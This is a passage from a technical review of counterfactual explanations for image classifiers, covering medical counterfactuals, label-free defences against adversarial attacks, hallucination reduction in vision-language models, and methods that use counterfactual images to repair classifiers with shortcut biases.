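With medical images, looking again may not show whether the classifier or the label is wrong. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k, one of their two main collections of skin photographs, contain errors and may not be based on laboratory examination of tissue. Their other main collection is more reliable. Of its 20,260 images, 13,072 have a diagnosis confirmed from tissue. Another 1,207 have a diagnosis based on experts' agreement about a single image, and 1,565 have one based on a method not specified in the records,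 which together make up about 14% of the collection. Most of the labels in these two groups may well be right, but an apparent error on one of these images is a poor starting point for explaining how the classifier works.

### Do the changes match medical knowledge?

Medical images have an advantage over digits because experts can say where the evidence should be. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a classifier missed a tumour, alongside a human's outline of the tumour and a small change that was enough to make the classifier report one.

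Their method avoids generative models, which might draw what they have learned about tumours in general. It starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the most similar training image that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Take the pixels that explain that label, meaning a minimal set that keeps the label when a mask covers everything else.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of those pixels' positions.
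4. Move the values inside the rectangle step by step towards the values of the explaining pixels, and classify the image after each step.
5. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

The better of two versions of the method changed the classifier's label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images, under fixed limits on how different the changed image could look. These sets contain every image the classifier labelled healthy, correctly or not, so the percentages don't measure how often the method corrects errors.

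The match with the tumour's outline is also weaker evidence than it seems. The rectangle's position comes from another patient's scan, so the change can land on the missed tumour because the two scans are similar, even if the classifier would respond just as strongly to a change elsewhere. Trying the same rectangle at many other positions would show whether the tumour's location matters. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

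In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, experts couldn't tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, and they found clinically meaningful lesions in the generated ones. This supports the realism of the images but doesn't establish that they are faithful to the classifier.

Marino and colleagues had likewise called their explanations satisfactory because they matched what experts know about attacks. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people may find an explanation clearer when it agrees with what they expect, so choosing explanations for their clarity can favour those that confirm existing beliefs. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the dermatologists describe any difference in their own words, without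 telling them which image the classifier considered malignant. Many of the differences they recorded were in the surrounding skin or the colour of the whole photograph, which dermatologists don't normally use.

### Testing a diagnosis

Suppose a correction of the misread 5 draws in its missing top bar. The network may have classified the 5 as a 3 because the bar was missing. Five tests could show whether this link is more than a coincidence.

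| Test | Expected result if the diagnosis is right | Published work that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search from other starting points | Most runs draw the bar | DeGrave and colleagues retrained their image generator |
| Correct similar images | The bar also appears in corrections of other 5s misread as 3s | Marino and colleagues averaged over many errors |
| Make the same change in other images | Adding a bar corrects other misread 5s, and erasing it from well-read 5s causes errors | DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 images |
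| Retrain the classifier | A new copy makes the same error, and the bar corrects it | Rahman and colleagues tested 15 melanoma classifiers |
| Compare the cost of other labels | The network needs a smaller change to read a 5 than an 8 or a 9 | Kuriabov and colleagues measured which labels small changes could reach, for ordinary digits |

The first two tests are fairly weak, because a method with a systematic bias can pass both. If a generator always draws 5s with a long top bar, the bar will appear in every run and every corrected 5. DeGrave and colleagues found that retrained generators changed the same attributes. This rules out an accident of one training run, but not a bias that all the generators share.

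Making the same change in other images without the generator avoids this problem. The dermatologists had noted that many counterfactual pairs differed in how pink the skin looked, so DeGrave and colleagues used a simple formula to shift only the colour of every photograph in their larger collection. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict a benign lesion and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict a malignant one, as the counterfactual images had suggested. They could do this only for colour, because no reliable technique could add or remove an irregular pigment network without altering other features.

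The result of such a test can be a single number. Bjøru and colleagues use the probability of sufficiency, a measure from the theory of causation. It is the probability that introducing the supposed cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. If 40 misread 5s lack a top bar and drawing one corrects 30 of them, the estimate is 0.75. The same amount of ink elsewhere should correct far fewer if the bar itself matters. One would also need to know how many correctly read 5s lack the bar, a comparison missing from the study of network connections.

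Rahman and colleagues tested the method itself most thoroughly. Their generator has a separate control for each of the seven checklist features, and they recorded how a classifier's score changed as they turned each one up. They first tried this on classifiers they had trained to detect a single known feature, to see whether the audit would find that feature.

The first attempt failed because of how the researchers had built one of these test classifiers. It was meant to detect a blue-white veil, which is rare. The training images with the highest and lowest veil scores differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels. The researchers then paired images that differed in one feature but were alike in the other six. With these pairs, the audit found the right feature for all 16 classifiers, and for all 12 in a second set whose labels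 came from a different model. TCAV, an established method based on concept directions like those of Abid and colleagues, found the right feature for 11 of the first 16.

Increasing irregular pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 melanoma classifiers (five training runs for each of three network designs) and in all six classifiers trained on a second collection of images. Increasing signs of regression, where part of a lesion has faded, clearly raised the score in classifiers trained on the first collection, but in only one of the six trained on the second. Someone auditing a single classifier could have concluded that both findings were equally reliable.

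Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so these could learn nothing real about melanoma. Eleven of them still responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other three features that the generator could reliably control. Classifiers trained on the correct diagnoses responded about four times as strongly on average, after adjusting for differences in the scale of the scores. A feature that comes first in every correction may therefore only be the easiest one for any network to detect.

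These experiments tested what the classifiers rely on in general, and someone would still have to apply them to a particular error. The pigmentation control raised the veil score more than it raised the pigmentation score, so Rahman and colleagues could not fully separate the two features.

Comparing how much an input must change to reach each alternative label requires at least three labels. The skin and brain classifiers have only two, so the true label is the only alternative to a wrong prediction. Marino and colleagues had three and could have measured how far a normal connection mistaken for an attack was from the "probe" label, but they report only the changes that led to the true label.

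## Can a prediction be corrected when the true label is unknown?

All the corrections described so far, including the faint noise that Kim and colleagues used, need the true label as their target. Using them to correct a deployed classifier's predictions would be circular, because anyone who has the label already has the right answer.

Suppose a program T changes an image x without knowing its label and passes the result to the classifier f. Together they form another classifier, f(T(x)). It can be more accurate than f only if T adds information, such as what undamaged photographs look like, or makes better use of what f has learned. If T receives the true label, the accuracy of f(T(x)) no longer reflects what f has learned, as with the network that Tao and colleagues trained on random labels.

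### Why the classifier's own scores are not enough

A classifier for the digits 3, 5 and 8 might misclassify a 5 as a 3. Without the true label, one could use the classifier's prediction as the target and change the image until the score for 3 rises by 1.

| Label | Score | Probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

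The prediction is still wrong, and the classifier is now more confident in it.

Another option is to find the smallest change that produces any other label. *DeepFool*'s linear formula gives the distance to a tie as the score gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The gap is 0.4 for 5 and 0.8 for 8, so if both gradients have length 2, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4 and the search ends at 5. That label is correct, but picking the label with the second-highest score would have given the same answer without changing a pixel. The two methods give different answers only if the classifier is much more sensitive in one direction. If the gradient lengths were 1 for 5 and 4 for 8, the distances would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the search would end at 8.

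Taking the runner-up also lowers accuracy unless one knows which predictions are wrong. If the probabilities are accurate, about 47 of 100 images with the scores in the table are 3s and 32 are 5s. Switching all the predictions from 3 to 5 would reduce the number of correct ones from about 47 to 32.

### Pushing the image towards the classifier's guess

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless uses the classifier's own prediction as the target. To protect the classifier against attacks, it adds a layer in front that moves the image two signed-gradient steps towards the predicted label, then passes the result to the classifier.

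A network trained to resist attacks classified 88.25% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly both with and without the layer, so the layer did not reduce its 11.75% error rate. Alfarra and colleagues expect this because the layer only makes the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts.

Yet accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. The layer achieves this by moving each image away from the decision boundary, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a perturbation that works, rather than by repairing attacked images. Alfarra and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the layer can get around it by attacking the bare classifier first. The layer then takes the wrong label as its target and pushes the image further towards it. Against such an attacker, accuracy is no better than the original 60.53%.

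They consider this attacker unrealistic because many online services reveal only their predictions. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the layer raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% against an attack that uses up to 10,000 queries. The layer is useful for preventing errors, but it doesn't correct predictions that are already wrong.

### Restoring the structure of the image

A method that repairs attacked images needs a signal other than the predicted label. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a network should represent crops of the same photograph more similarly than crops of different photographs. Checking this requires no labels, so it is a form of self-supervision.

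The method trains a small extra network on clean images. The network uses the classifier's internal features to turn each crop into a code, so that crops of the same image get similar codes. A contrastive loss measures how well this works. If two crops of one image have a similarity of 0.9, and their similarity to a crop of another image is 0.1, the loss is about 0.02 with the paper's scaling. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.31.

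Attacks on the classifier turn out to raise this loss too, although the attacker never aims at it. The correction therefore tries to lower it again:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Make four randomly cropped and recoloured versions, and compute the contrastive loss against versions of other images.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any change above the limit, which is twice the attacker's.
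4. Repeat for 40 steps, then classify the image.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of one attack-resistant network from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. It raised the accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 34.4% under the same attack.

The 7.6-point gain for the resistant network is probably an overestimate. With the correction in place, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 63.83%, lower than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack is supposed to be stronger. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which re-tested the method, suggests a likely reason. When AutoAttack finds no perturbation that fools the network, it returns the original image, so many images reach the correction unchanged. Under the most damaging attack in each case, accuracy is 60.22% without the correction and 63.83% with it,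 a gain of 3.6 points.

An attacker who knows about the correction can try to keep the contrastive loss low while fooling the classifier. Mao and colleagues tested this on a weaker network and found that the attacker did better by ignoring the correction. Against an attack that ignored it, the correction raised accuracy from 52.40% to 54.59%. When the attacker gave enough weight to the contrastive loss, the correction no longer helped, but the attack became so much weaker that accuracy was 60.8% with or without the correction.

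The program can't tell attacked images from clean ones, so it has to change both. In Mao and colleagues' plots, accuracy on clean images often falls as the limit on the size of the change rises.

### Moving the image away from where it is

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, try to leave clean images unchanged. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, converts an image and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors, then picks the label whose phrase has the vector most similar to the image's.

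Xing and colleagues noticed that slight random noise moves the code of an attacked image unusually little, which they call "false stability". Their method, test-time counterattacks, uses this as a warning sign:

1. Add random noise of up to 4 brightness levels and measure how far the code moves, as a fraction of its length.
2. If the fraction is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still added.
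3. Otherwise, take two gradient steps that move the code as far as possible from where it started, again changing no pixel by more than 4 levels.
4. Average the perturbations from all stages, with 87% of the weight on the last, and classify the result.

The search has no target label, so it only moves the image away from its current code. This assumes that an attack has given the image a bad code and that most moves away from it are improvements.

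On average over 16 datasets, accuracy under attacks of 1 brightness level rose from 2.70% to 39.17%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39%. Random noise alone left it at 59.34%, so the method must have counterattacked many clean images by mistake.

They also adapted the anti-adversary layer to CLIP and tested it on images attacked without the layer in place. The layer raised accuracy under attack only to 12.01% and lowered clean accuracy to 57.35%. It evidently doesn't always preserve CLIP's label, perhaps because making an image more similar to one phrase can make it even more similar to another.

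These results assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not what the user does to the image afterwards. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the counterattack may be able to defeat it. Their method also needs more steps against stronger attacks, and the user normally doesn't know how strong an attack is.

### Attacked images and ordinary errors

| Method and test | Clean images, before and after | Attacked images, before and after |
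|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues, resistant network, CIFAR-10 | 88.25% → 88.25% | 60.53% → 79.21% |
| Alfarra and colleagues, ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 93.7% | 4.8% → 72.7% |
| Mao and colleagues, resistant network, CIFAR-10 | often falls | 60.22% → 67.79% |
| Xing and colleagues, CLIP, average of 16 datasets | 61.51% → 59.75% | 2.70% → 39.17% |
| Xing and colleagues, the same with attacks of 4 levels | 61.51% → 55.99% | 0.09% → 20.63% |
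| Xing and colleagues, CLIP, ImageNet | 59.69% → 49.39% | 1.15% → 38.41% |

The attacks differ between rows, so comparing the rows doesn't show which method is best. But in every row, accuracy rises on attacked images and stays the same or falls on clean ones.

If a program removed every attack perfectly, each image would return to its original form, and the classifier would give it the same label as before the attack. For CLIP on ImageNet, accuracy would return to 59.69%. The other 40.31% of images would still be misclassified, because CLIP gets them wrong even without an attack.

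An attack also leaves traces, such as a high contrastive loss or a code that hardly moves when noise is added. A badly written 5 generally has neither, since its crops resemble one another as closely as those of any other digit and noise moves its code by a normal amount. Methods based on detecting damage therefore have nothing to repair, and Xing and colleagues designed their threshold so that such an image would receive only random noise.

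Some ordinary errors come from damage to the image, such as heavy noise or overexposure. A program that models what clean images look like might correct these errors without the true label. Mao and colleagues expect their method to work for any corruption that makes an image look unnatural, though they tested it on deliberate attacks.

The one surprising exception in the CLIP results is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where clean accuracy rose from 42.59% to 53.24%, so the method must have corrected at least a tenth of the images. Random noise alone gave the same figure, which means the counterattack contributed nothing. Averaged over the 16 datasets, noise raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Combining CLIP's predictions for nine flipped and cropped versions of each image raised the average by 0.28 points.

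### Designing objects to be recognised

Using the true label to correct a prediction isn't circular when one party knows the label and another needs the prediction. For example, a carmaker knows that its product is a car, but another vehicle's classifier has to predict this from a camera image. The carmaker can therefore search in advance for changes that lead to the correct prediction and apply them to the car.

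In *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) call such changes assistive signals. They first altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs directly, using the true label as the target. VGG16's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.8%, and InceptionV3's from 85.9% to 95.2%. ShuffleNetV2's fell from 80.3% to 77.6%, so a search can lower accuracy even with the right target, perhaps because its steps are too long.

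An object has to be recognisable from many angles and in different light. Pestana and colleagues therefore worked with three-dimensional computer models and a renderer through which gradients can pass:

1. Render the object from several viewpoints and under different lighting.
2. Classify the pictures and compute the loss for the true label.
3. Trace the gradient back through the renderer to the object's surface, and change its colours to lower the loss.
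4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The change can cover the whole surface or only a patch. DenseNet121 misclassified a model of a traffic sign from all three test viewpoints. With a patch made this way on the sign, DenseNet121 classified it correctly from all three, with confidences of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.70. A patch made from flat photographs corrected none of the three predictions.

A carmaker can't know which classifier other vehicles use, so the signal also has to work on networks it was not made for. Pestana and colleagues made full-surface textures for a car with four networks and tried each on the other three, from three viewpoints. By a count of their results, the networks recognised the car in 17 of 36 cases, compared with 6 of 36 for the unaltered car. A stronger change that left out the windows, lights and tyres worked in only 3 of 36, fewer than for the unaltered car. The search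 seems to have exploited quirks of individual networks, like the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in small perturbations.

The full textures also show what the networks associate with a car. The search drew door handles that the plain model lacked, and drew rectangular headlights, like those of other jeeps, on a jeep with round ones. It tended to make traffic light housings black rather than grey or yellow. Pestana and colleagues call these patterns "robust designs" and suggest that manufacturers could learn from them.

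In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues developed the same idea and tested it on standard benchmarks, in simulated robotics and in the real world. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes one application, in which patches on landing pads helped drones land more reliably. The landing pad's label never changes, so the designer needs to supply it only once.

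A patch of this kind works somewhat like a barcode, and it could mislead a classifier if someone put it on the wrong object. Pestana and colleagues try to prevent this by using only pictures of the intended class to make a patch. But this does not steer the search away from patterns that also affect other objects. To do that, the search would have to include pictures of other classes and penalise any change in their labels.

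### Image noise for vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures often report objects that aren't there. This error, called object hallucination, occurs even on ordinary, unattacked photographs. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reduce it by adding faint noise to the image, and they search for that noise without using the correct answers.

Their reasoning is that a model sometimes answers from habit rather than from the picture. Asked whether there is a dog in a photograph of a park, it may say yes because parks often contain dogs. An answer that stays the same when the picture is almost unreadable probably doesn't depend on the picture. The method compares three outputs:

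- A, the answer to the question about the picture with the corrective noise;
- D, the model's description of the same picture when it receives no question;
- N, its description of a heavily noised copy, also without a question.

CLIP's text encoder turns these into codes and measures the similarity S between them. The search then looks for noise that makes

w₁ · S(A, D) − w₂ · S(A, N) − w₃ · S(D, N)

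as large as possible, where the w's are positive weights. In other words, the answer should agree with what the model describes unprompted, and both should differ from what it describes when it can hardly see the picture. The method estimates the gradient by trying ten random changes to the image, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The supervision comes from the model's own outputs and from CLIP's measure of how similar texts are in meaning. However, Zhang and colleagues set the weights and the strength of the heavy noise separately for each model. Choosing these settings by accuracy requires some true labels, though not one for each new image.

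Eight models were tested on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Accuracy rose for every model on all three kinds of question, by between 0.34 and 2.81 percentage points. With 3,000 questions of each kind, that is about 10 to 84 more right answers. The largest gain took Intern-VL2 from 82.00% to 84.81% on questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. When Intern-VL2 wrote short captions for 1,000 photographs, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 7.5% to 6.6%.

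Random noise of the same strength gave worse results for all eight models, so the direction of the change matters. The strength also matters, because Intern-VL2 did worse than with no noise when the limit was raised from the standard 2 (apparently in brightness levels) to 16 or more.

These gains are small, but they are better evidence than anything in the table of attacks that label-free correction can work on ordinary errors. The extra information comes from prompting the same model differently. This limits the method, because if the model's free description also mentions the absent dog, the search favors answers that repeat the mistake. The method is also slow, since every trial change requires new answers from the model. Zhang and colleagues report that using a smaller model during the search can cut the computation to an eighth.

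Two methods correct the same kind of error without changing the user's picture. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses altered images beforehand to find directions in the model's internal states that are associated with hallucination. When the model is in use, the method removes the part of each state that lies in those directions. For example, if the first coordinate were the hallucination direction, the state (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This takes almost no extra time, whereas a search over pixels has to start again for every image. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores from which the model picks its next word, rather than its internal states, so that the description fits the picture more closely.

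## Can corrected images be used to repair the classifier?

One way to repair a classifier with a corrected image is to add the image to the training data with its true label. This changes the weights less than training on the misclassified original would, because the classifier already labels the corrected image correctly.

Training lowers a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Suppose a classifier that only distinguishes 5s from 3s gives a badly written 5 a 0.1 probability of being a 5.

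| Training image, always labelled 5 | Probability of 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The misread original | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| A correction that stops at the decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| A correction that continues well past the boundary | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| A well-read 5, altered until the classifier reads a 3 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The more confident the classifier is in the true label of a corrected image, the lower the loss on that image and the less useful it is as a training example. Anyone who knows the true label can also train on the original image. Computing a correction for training is therefore only useful if it adds something that the original and its label don't provide.

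The original and corrected images might be useful as a pair, because they differ only in the perturbation. The direction of the perturbation might also show how the classifier's score should respond to changes. Or a person could judge whether the change was relevant to the class, which would add knowledge from outside the classifier.

### Adding counterfactuals to the training data

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods, including PIECE, that pair a neural network with a more transparent program, which explains the network's predictions through similar cases. It also describes a study of grass growth on more than 6,000 Irish dairy farms, in which Temraz and colleagues used counterfactuals as extra training data.

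Temraz and colleagues used records from 2013 to 2016 to predict growth in 2018, when a very hot summer made past records less useful. Their method first finds pairs of real records, one from normal climate and one from unusual climate, that differ in at most two features. To make a new record, it takes another real record, finds the pair most similar to it, and copies in the features that differ within that pair. Adding more than 2,500 records of unusual conditions made this way significantly improved predictions for the disrupted months of 2018.

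A standard method that searches for counterfactuals by optimisation gave no similar improvement. It is closer to the pixel searches in this report, so those searches may not help either. The copied values may have helped because they all came from real farms. Keane and colleagues also report gains on a wide range of other datasets, but they do not show that the method improves an image classifier. Kenny and Keane's test of PIECE images doesn't settle this either, because it left out the ordinary training images.

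*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, by Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), describes an experiment in which a network had to list which of 80 kinds of object a photograph contained. Some objects usually appear together, such as bicycles and people, so a network can learn to report a person whenever it detects a bicycle. To make the counterfactual examples, a program erased one kind of object from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background, and the label for that object was changed to "absent".

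Adding these edited photographs to the training data raised the network's mean average precision (a score for how well it ranks images that contain an object above those that don't) from 58.1% to 64.0% on edited test photographs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on unedited ones. Counterfactuals lowered accuracy in a text experiment in the same paper, where the network judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding human-edited sentences to the training data reduced accuracy on the original test sentences from 42.0% to 39.1%.

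### Training the gradient to follow the difference

Ordinary training shuffles the images, so the network never learns which edited photograph belongs to which original. Teney and colleagues use this information through an extra loss, which they call gradient supervision. For an image x and its counterfactual x′, the loss is

1 − cos(∇f(x), x′ − x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score for the class that changes, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Aligning them makes the score respond as strongly as possible to the change that altered the label.

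Whether this loss can repair the classifier depends on where the counterfactual comes from. In the four-pixel example, where the gradient of the score gap is (2, −1, 0.5, 1), three corrections from earlier sections give very different losses.

| Correction | How it was chosen | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.16, −0.08, 0.04, 0.08) | smallest by L2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0, 0, 0) | smallest by L1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
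| (0, 0, 0.333, 0.333) | brightens pixels 3 and 4 together, as one stroke | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The smallest L2 correction is a multiple of the classifier's gradient, so its loss is already zero and training on it changes nothing. Training on the L1 correction would push the classifier to rely on the first pixel alone, only because of the choice of norm. Only the stroke adds information missing from the classifier, which is that the two pixels belong together in real images. In a deep network, the gradient changes during the search, so the loss for an L2 correction wouldn't be exactly zero, but the search still mostly follows the gradient that training is supposed to improve.

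The pairs in the photograph experiment avoid this problem because they come from people's annotations of where each object is. The table gives the mean average precision for three networks trained on the edited photographs. The last column covers edited photographs with combinations of objects that never occur in the training data.

| Training | Unedited photographs | Edited photographs | New combinations |
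|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient loss | 72.1% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Gradient loss, true pairs | 72.9% | 65.2% | 57.7% |
| Gradient loss, random pairs | 71.8% | 63.9% | 56.1% |

The gains are small, but they seem to come from pairing images that belong together, since the random pairs impose the same kind of constraint on the gradient and bring no benefit.

In a second experiment, Teney and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about pictures. They made counterfactuals by hiding the regions that people had looked at when answering, and marked every answer as wrong for the edited pictures. These counterfactuals were available for only about 7% of the training questions. Adding the gradient loss raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% on the main test, and from 44.2% to 46.2% when the network received only the relevant regions.

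Both experiments apply the loss to features that another network extracted from the pictures, not to pixels. They therefore do not show whether aligning an image classifier's pixel gradient would work as well. The loss also slows training, because each batch needs two extra backward passes through the network.

### Asking whether the change was relevant

The third approach uses changes that alter the prediction for the wrong reason. It began with a classifier for rat ovarian follicles, which Bender, Anders and colleagues described in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) A follicle counts as "growing" rather than "primordial" if it has extra layers of a certain kind of cell. When the researchers generated counterfactual images, the follicles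 became larger or smaller instead of gaining or losing layers. The classifier was using size as a shortcut, which heat maps of the important pixels had not revealed.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation turns this discovery into a repair:

1. Take a training image and choose a target label other than its true label.
2. Use a generative model to change the image until the classifier gives it the target label.
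3. Show both images to a "teacher", who decides whether the true class has changed as well.
4. If it hasn't, add the changed image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

If the search enlarges a primordial follicle without adding cells, the expert rejects the change, and the enlarged follicle enters the training data labeled primordial. The expert only has to compare two pictures and doesn't need to know in advance what shortcut the classifier has learned. In one variant, a program groups similar changes so the expert can reject a whole group at once.

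The 2023 version also added images whose class had really changed, with their new label, but the algorithm in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out. One example in the paper is a classifier for blond hair, trained on photographs with very few blond men. A search for a "not blond" version of a blond woman's photograph sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher labels this image as still blond, and it adds to a group that the training data lacked. If only 8 of the 400 images in a class break the shortcut, adding 100 more such images lowers the share that follow it from 98% to about 78%.

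The target in step 1 is never the true label, so these images are not corrective counterfactuals. Most start from a right prediction and end with a wrong one, like adversarial examples, but with a change that people can see. This makes them better training material. An image that the classifier assigns to the wrong class with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 1.61, against 0.69 at the boundary. Bender and colleagues set the search to reach 0.8 because training on boundary images hardly changes the classifier. A much higher probability would weaken the connection between the changed image and the original.

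A correction could still suggest which new training images to make. Suppose the search corrects a misread 5 by removing a speck of dirt, and a person confirms that the speck has nothing to do with being a 5. One could then add similar specks to 5s and 3s that the classifier reads correctly, keep their labels, and retrain with these new images.

### A comparison of repair methods

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this method with four others. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for using it. All four need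 labels that say which images contain the shortcut.

The study used five collections of images, each with two classes and one known shortcut:

- small squares to be classified by brightness, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut;
- smiling and unsmiling faces, with a watermark;
- blond and other hair, with the person's gender;
- tissue with and without cancer, with the colour cast of two hospitals' slides;
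- the rat follicles, with their size.

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four collections, with 800 training images and 200 validation images per version. In the "symmetric" version, the shortcut gives the right class for 98% of the images in both classes. In the "asymmetric" version, it gives the right class for 98% of the images in one class and is absent from half of the images in the other. Each rare group has only eight training images. The follicle collection was too small for this, so they used it unchanged.

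They then measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups and then the accuracy for the worst group. The other four methods had correct group labels.

| Images | Average before repair | Best of the other four | Counterfactual repair | Worst group, before and after counterfactual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 1.8% → 88.3% |
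| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 12.0% → 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 7.3% → 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 1.0% → 84.4% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 38.2% → 52.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 40.6% → 67.9% |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 9.2% → 45.9% |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% | 42.1% → 36.2% |
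| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

Counterfactual repair had the best average in six of the nine cases and was the only method that helped much with blond hair. It failed on the asymmetric cancer images, where the average stayed the same and the worst group did worse. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated slides looked realistic to them, but they lacked the expertise in tissue needed to judge such images.

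The comparison favours counterfactual repair because the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on a balanced version of the data. Anyone who had such data in practice could train the classifier on them directly. DFR was also at a disadvantage, because it works best with images held out of the original training, and here it had to reuse images that the network had usually already memorised. Both researchers had also worked on counterfactual repair, so the test is not independent.

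However, the four rival methods would rarely have correct group labels in practice. When the researchers tried to get them with a tool that groups similar heat maps, they got usable labels for only five of the nine cases, and the rival methods usually did worse with these labels.

Choosing between versions of a repaired network was also difficult, because with only two validation images in a rare group, one lucky prediction raises the average accuracy across groups by 12.5 points. Counterfactual repair instead uses "feedback accuracy", the share of its changes to validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This requires no group labels, but the teacher must again judge the images.

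The method also required the most computation of the five. It needs a diffusion model trained on the same images, and the researchers generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, about 4,000 for most of the collections. By comparison, P-ClArC typically took one or two minutes to fine-tune a network. When the cancer case failed, the researchers could not search systematically for better settings because generating so many images took too much computation.

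### Training on amended attacks

A classifier can also be trained on faintly perturbed images without a teacher model. Adversarial training does this, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. Yu, Chen and Gan (2023), in *Adversarial Amendment is the Only Force Capable of Transforming an Enemy*, claim that their method, AdvAmd, raises that accuracy by about 1.2% to 2.5%.

AdvAmd makes three changes to adversarial training. It adds intermediate images, which contain 50% to 70% of an attack's perturbation and keep their original label. It uses a separate set of normalisation layers for attacked images, because these images have different statistics from ordinary ones. It also gives more weight to classes that are easy to attack. For example, a class gets a weight of 0.7 if changing an image into or out of it has an average difficulty of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

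Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately. These are the results for one ImageNet classifier and a weak attack.

| Parts in use | Change in accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Intermediate images | −1.3 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.4 |
| Class weights | +0.5 |
| Separate normalisation and class weights | +2.3 |
| All three | +2.5 |

AdvAmd's intermediate images lower accuracy when used without the method's other parts, and add only 0.2 points when used with them. Most of the gain therefore comes from how the network handles the attacked images. Like counterfactual repair, AdvAmd starts from perturbations that push images towards a wrong label, so its results don't directly show that corrections improve a classifier.

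### How a repair can go wrong

Training on corrections that look like noise could strengthen the classifier's reliance on such noise, which is what made the corrections possible. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn to classify from faint perturbations alone. If an image of a 5 is corrected with noise and added to the training data with the label 5, the network may learn to associate that noise more strongly with fives. Adversarial training does the opposite, since it pairs noise that pushes the prediction toward 3 with the label 5.

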